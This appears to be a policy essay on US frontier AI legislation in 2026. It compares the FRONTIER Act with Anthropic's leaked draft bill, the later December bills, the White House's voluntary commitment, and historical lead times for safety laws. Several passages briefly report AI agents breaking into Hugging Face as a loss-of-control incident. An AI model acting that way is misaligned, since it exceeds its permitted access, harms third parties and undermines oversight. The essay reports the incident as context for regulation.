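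On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That was 107 days after the Mythos announcement, which is quick for Congress. Other people had already worked out many of the ideas, which helped. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and two California bills from February 2025 had proposed ways to organise outside checks. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

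The FRONTIER Act then stalled. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) found that none of eleven other or related AI bills had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave Trump's continued opposition to regulation as one reason.

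By then Congress was hearing demands for binding rules from people who agreed on little else. In September, OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately. The same day, twenty organisations sent Senate leaders the letter that ARI published. They asked for enforceable safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

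The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. In August, it invited AI companies to review its safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and strong internal controls. The commitment carries no legal penalty, though a company that ignores it may embarrass itself.

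In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had set out six principles for AI legislation by early October, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had come close to proposing a bipartisan bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). If that account is right, Anthropic helped delay binding rules even though it was one of the companies asking for them. The account doesn't describe the disagreements, so Anthropic may have wanted a stronger bill or a weaker one.

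On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Three weeks later, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavy regulation, but points out that Trump could veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

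By 4 December, lawmakers were considering three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.
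- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before each release.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version of FRONTIER. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one.

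Amodei was therefore right that clearer evidence would change what politicians were willing to propose. In January he had asked only for disclosure, and by December members of both parties were backing a bill that could restrict AI research. But proposing a law takes less agreement than passing one. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser, said in March that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, but Congress still hasn't passed one.

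### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The fullest argument of the autumn was over how a binding law should work, with Anthropic's draft on one side and the July version of the FRONTIER Act on the other. Details of the July version come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft, October |
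|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private organisations that the Commerce Department licenses after checking their methods and independence | Private organisations that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| What the government must show | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
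| How a court treats the government's view | It can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or unlawful | It decides every question afresh |
| State laws | Overrides state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Much the same, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Nearly the same amount of harm would justify blocking a model under either bill. The bills differ on who decides whether the risk exists and what happens while that is still disputed.

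Suppose Calder AI, the invented developer, has grown to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so the FRONTIER Act requires it to have a licensed evaluator. The evaluator concludes that Calder's new model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and has 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without hearing from Calder first if the danger leaves no time. Calder must stop when it receives the order.

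Calder then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. The provisional order lapses within 45 days unless the Secretary first makes a full written finding and issues a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost Calder $10 million a day.

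Under Anthropic's draft, Calder's evaluator would also have 72 hours to report the risk. The Commerce Department would then have to go to court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. Calder could presumably keep the model available until a judge ruled.

The FRONTIER Act's orders can also cover development and use inside the company, which fills the gap that Mowshowitz found in Amodei's June proposals. The Act's definition of a reportable incident is wider than California's because it includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt. Under it, a company in OpenAI's position in July would have found it harder to argue that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable.

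Hashim wrote that Anthropic's draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, citing several other critics. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noted that a court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the limits on state courts would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law. Bullock expected self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Because the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or models, only Congress could have strengthened it later.

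The charge is convincing about the states, because they would lose powers they have now and the draft would put nothing comparable in their place. It is harder to assess for the federal government, which has no law written for blocking dangerous models. The draft would give the Commerce Department a formal way to do this, but the administration restricted Claude Fable 5 in June without one. The FRONTIER Act would also limit such action by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

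An Anthropic spokesperson first told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and contained sensible policies, according to Bot Mutiny. Criticism then put the company on the defensive, according to Gold (2026) in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, was more cautious. He said policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Some of its ideas, such as those in an essay by Amodei on pacing AI development, were too new to put into legal language. He conceded the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change.

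Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but thought this made matters worse, because a company's draft becomes a starting point for negotiation and Anthropic had shown which compromises it would accept. This criticism seems fair. A more sympathetic explanation is that, after the order against Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wanted the government to have to go through a judge before acting against it. In June Amodei had asked for protections against arbitrary decisions. But the FRONTIER Act also offers some, including the hearing, the time limits and court review, without making the government wait for a judge before acting.

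None of the three December bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. If that remains true after negotiation, a federal law would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, as the coalition asked in September.

### How long AI laws have taken

Laws that passed are a better guide to lead times than bills that haven't. Lead times in the table run from a law's introduction, which usually comes some time after people first accept the evidence.

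| Law | Introduced | Signed | Main duties begin | Introduction to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025; rewritten July 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months, or 6 from the rewrite |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | about 22 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 51 months |
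| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026, later postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 63 months as planned, now 79 and 87 |

Senator Wiener's bill took effect six months after it was rewritten, which is the best case because much of the preparation had already been done during the debate over SB 1047. New York took almost four times as long to bring very similar duties into force.

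The European Union was slower still, but its law goes further than the two states' disclosure laws. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission could not fine companies for breaking these rules until August 2026.

The EU's record offers some support to both sides of the dispute. The Commission's original proposal in 2021 focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators had to add one. The drafters had prepared for the wrong thing, which is what Amodei warned about. But because a bill was already in progress, legislators could add the new rules to it, and those rules took effect 32 months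 after ChatGPT appeared. A legislature without a bill already in progress might well have taken longer.

The high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply weren't ready. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, nine months before the deadline. Passing a law early therefore doesn't guarantee early protection if the work it depends on is unfinished, and American legislators may face the same problem.

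The American bills also allow a lot of time for preparation. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules, and developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. The largest developers would not need a licensed evaluator until a year after the regulator had licensed the first one with room for a client. If that first license took nine months, the evaluations might not start until 21 months after the bill became law.

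Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, which would be very fast, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, eight months after the end of the one-to-two-year window in Amodei's January forecast. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

Both bills would let officials act sooner in emergencies. The power to halt a model would start almost immediately under the SAFE AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act sets no waiting period for emergency orders. This is sensible, because an official can sign an order long before anyone has built a testing system. But for the first year or more, that official would have to decide whether a model was dangerous without the evaluations the law was meant to supply.

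### Laws that followed disasters

Congress has sometimes moved much faster. In his June essay, Amodei took aircraft regulation as his model, and the regulation of medicines is also a common comparison. In both cases, the main American laws came after a disaster.

| Law | Event that prompted it | Signed | Time from event to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | A poisonous medicine kills more than 100 people, autumn 1937 | 25 June 1938 | about 8 months |
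| Federal Aviation Act | Two airliners collide over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, 30 June 1956 | 23 August 1958 | about 26 months |
| Drug Amendments of 1962 | The American public learns about thalidomide, 15 July 1962 | 10 October 1962 | under 3 months |

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold it without testing its safety. No law required such a test. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution". The 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and this requirement took effect immediately.

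Reformers had been trying to pass such a law since 1933. In those eight months, Congress passed a bill that it had already been debating for more than four years.

The thalidomide law was similar. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA had refused to approve it, but few Americans knew this until the *Washington Post* reported it in July 1962. The evidence had been available to a careful decision-maker for more than seven months before it became widely known, and Congress then acted in 87 days.

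Senator Estes Kefauver had a bill ready because he had been investigating the drug industry since 1959. His main concerns were high prices and drugs that didn't work, so the law's best-known requirement was that companies prove their drugs work. Thalidomide's problem, however, was safety. The law also improved safety, for instance by requiring the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold. Previously, a company could go ahead if the agency had not objected in time. Still, a disaster can lead lawmakers to pass whichever bill is ready, whether or not it addresses the problem the disaster exposed.

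Aviation took longer. More than two years passed between the fatal Grand Canyon collision and the law creating the agency that Amodei wants to imitate. In 1957, Congress set up a temporary board to modernise air traffic control. Military jets then hit two more airliners, in April and May 1958, killing 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for the new agency the day after the May collision, and President Eisenhower signed it three months later.

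These examples can't show that legislators need deaths before they act quickly, since each is famous partly because of the deaths. SB 53 passed quickly without any, though it also required little of companies. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a better counterexample. Scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985, governments agreed to binding limits in September 1987 without anyone having to identify victims, and the treaty took effect in January 1989. But reaching agreement still took 28 months, much longer than Congress took in 1938 or 1962, and the ozone hole was growing over years rather than months.

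AI harms in 2026 were mostly break-ins, stolen money and alarming behaviour that did limited damage. About as much time has passed since the Mythos announcement as Congress took to pass the 1938 law after the first deaths. Given this record, it isn't surprising that Congress hasn't finished a bill.

The three bills improve the chances of a fast response if something worse happens, because Congress would already have drafts to work from. Defenders of Amodei's plan can fairly count that as progress. But the drafts would help least with an engineered pandemic, his greatest worry, because even a law passed within three months of its start would come too late to prevent it. The laws of 1938 and 1958 also followed disasters, but society could bear those losses, and the laws could still prevent the next poisoning or collision.

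### What moved faster than statutes

The fastest action of the year was the order against Claude Fable 5, which gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. The executive branch kept that kind of influence over releases. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The current informal approach can respond to a new danger the same day, but developers can't look up what they have to prove, other companies can't tell whether they would get the same treatment, and the public doesn't learn why officials let a model through.

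A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but can't impose new duties on private companies unless an existing law provides the power. The next president can also revoke the order.

The Federal Trade Commission didn't have to wait for a new law either. It began investigating AI companies in the summer and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models, so existing powers can put real pressure on a company.

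The FTC can act only against unfair or deceptive practices. If Calder promised a month of outside testing and skipped it, that could be deceptive. But if Calder said it would spend one afternoon asking its model about pathogens, and did so, it would have deceived nobody. The FTC could call the release unfair, but it would have to show that the release caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it. That is difficult when the feared harm is an unlikely catastrophe, and more so when the model has no customers, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FDA was in much the same position in 1937, when it could punish the seller of a poisonous medicine only for misnaming it.

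The Joint Commitment has moved faster than any of the bills. On 3 December, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also set dates in January for control standards and reviews by their boards (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors about three months after signing. Illinois is the only state to require audits, and its requirement doesn't take effect until 2028.

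Those auditors could be useful even to people who want a law, since every bill relies on evaluators who will need experienced staff. But the agreement covers only six companies, and it gives the government no power to enforce the deadlines or to stop a release if an auditor finds something alarming. A company under pressure from a rival could decide that it can no longer keep its promises, as Anthropic did in February when it revised its safety policy to drop the implied promise to pause.
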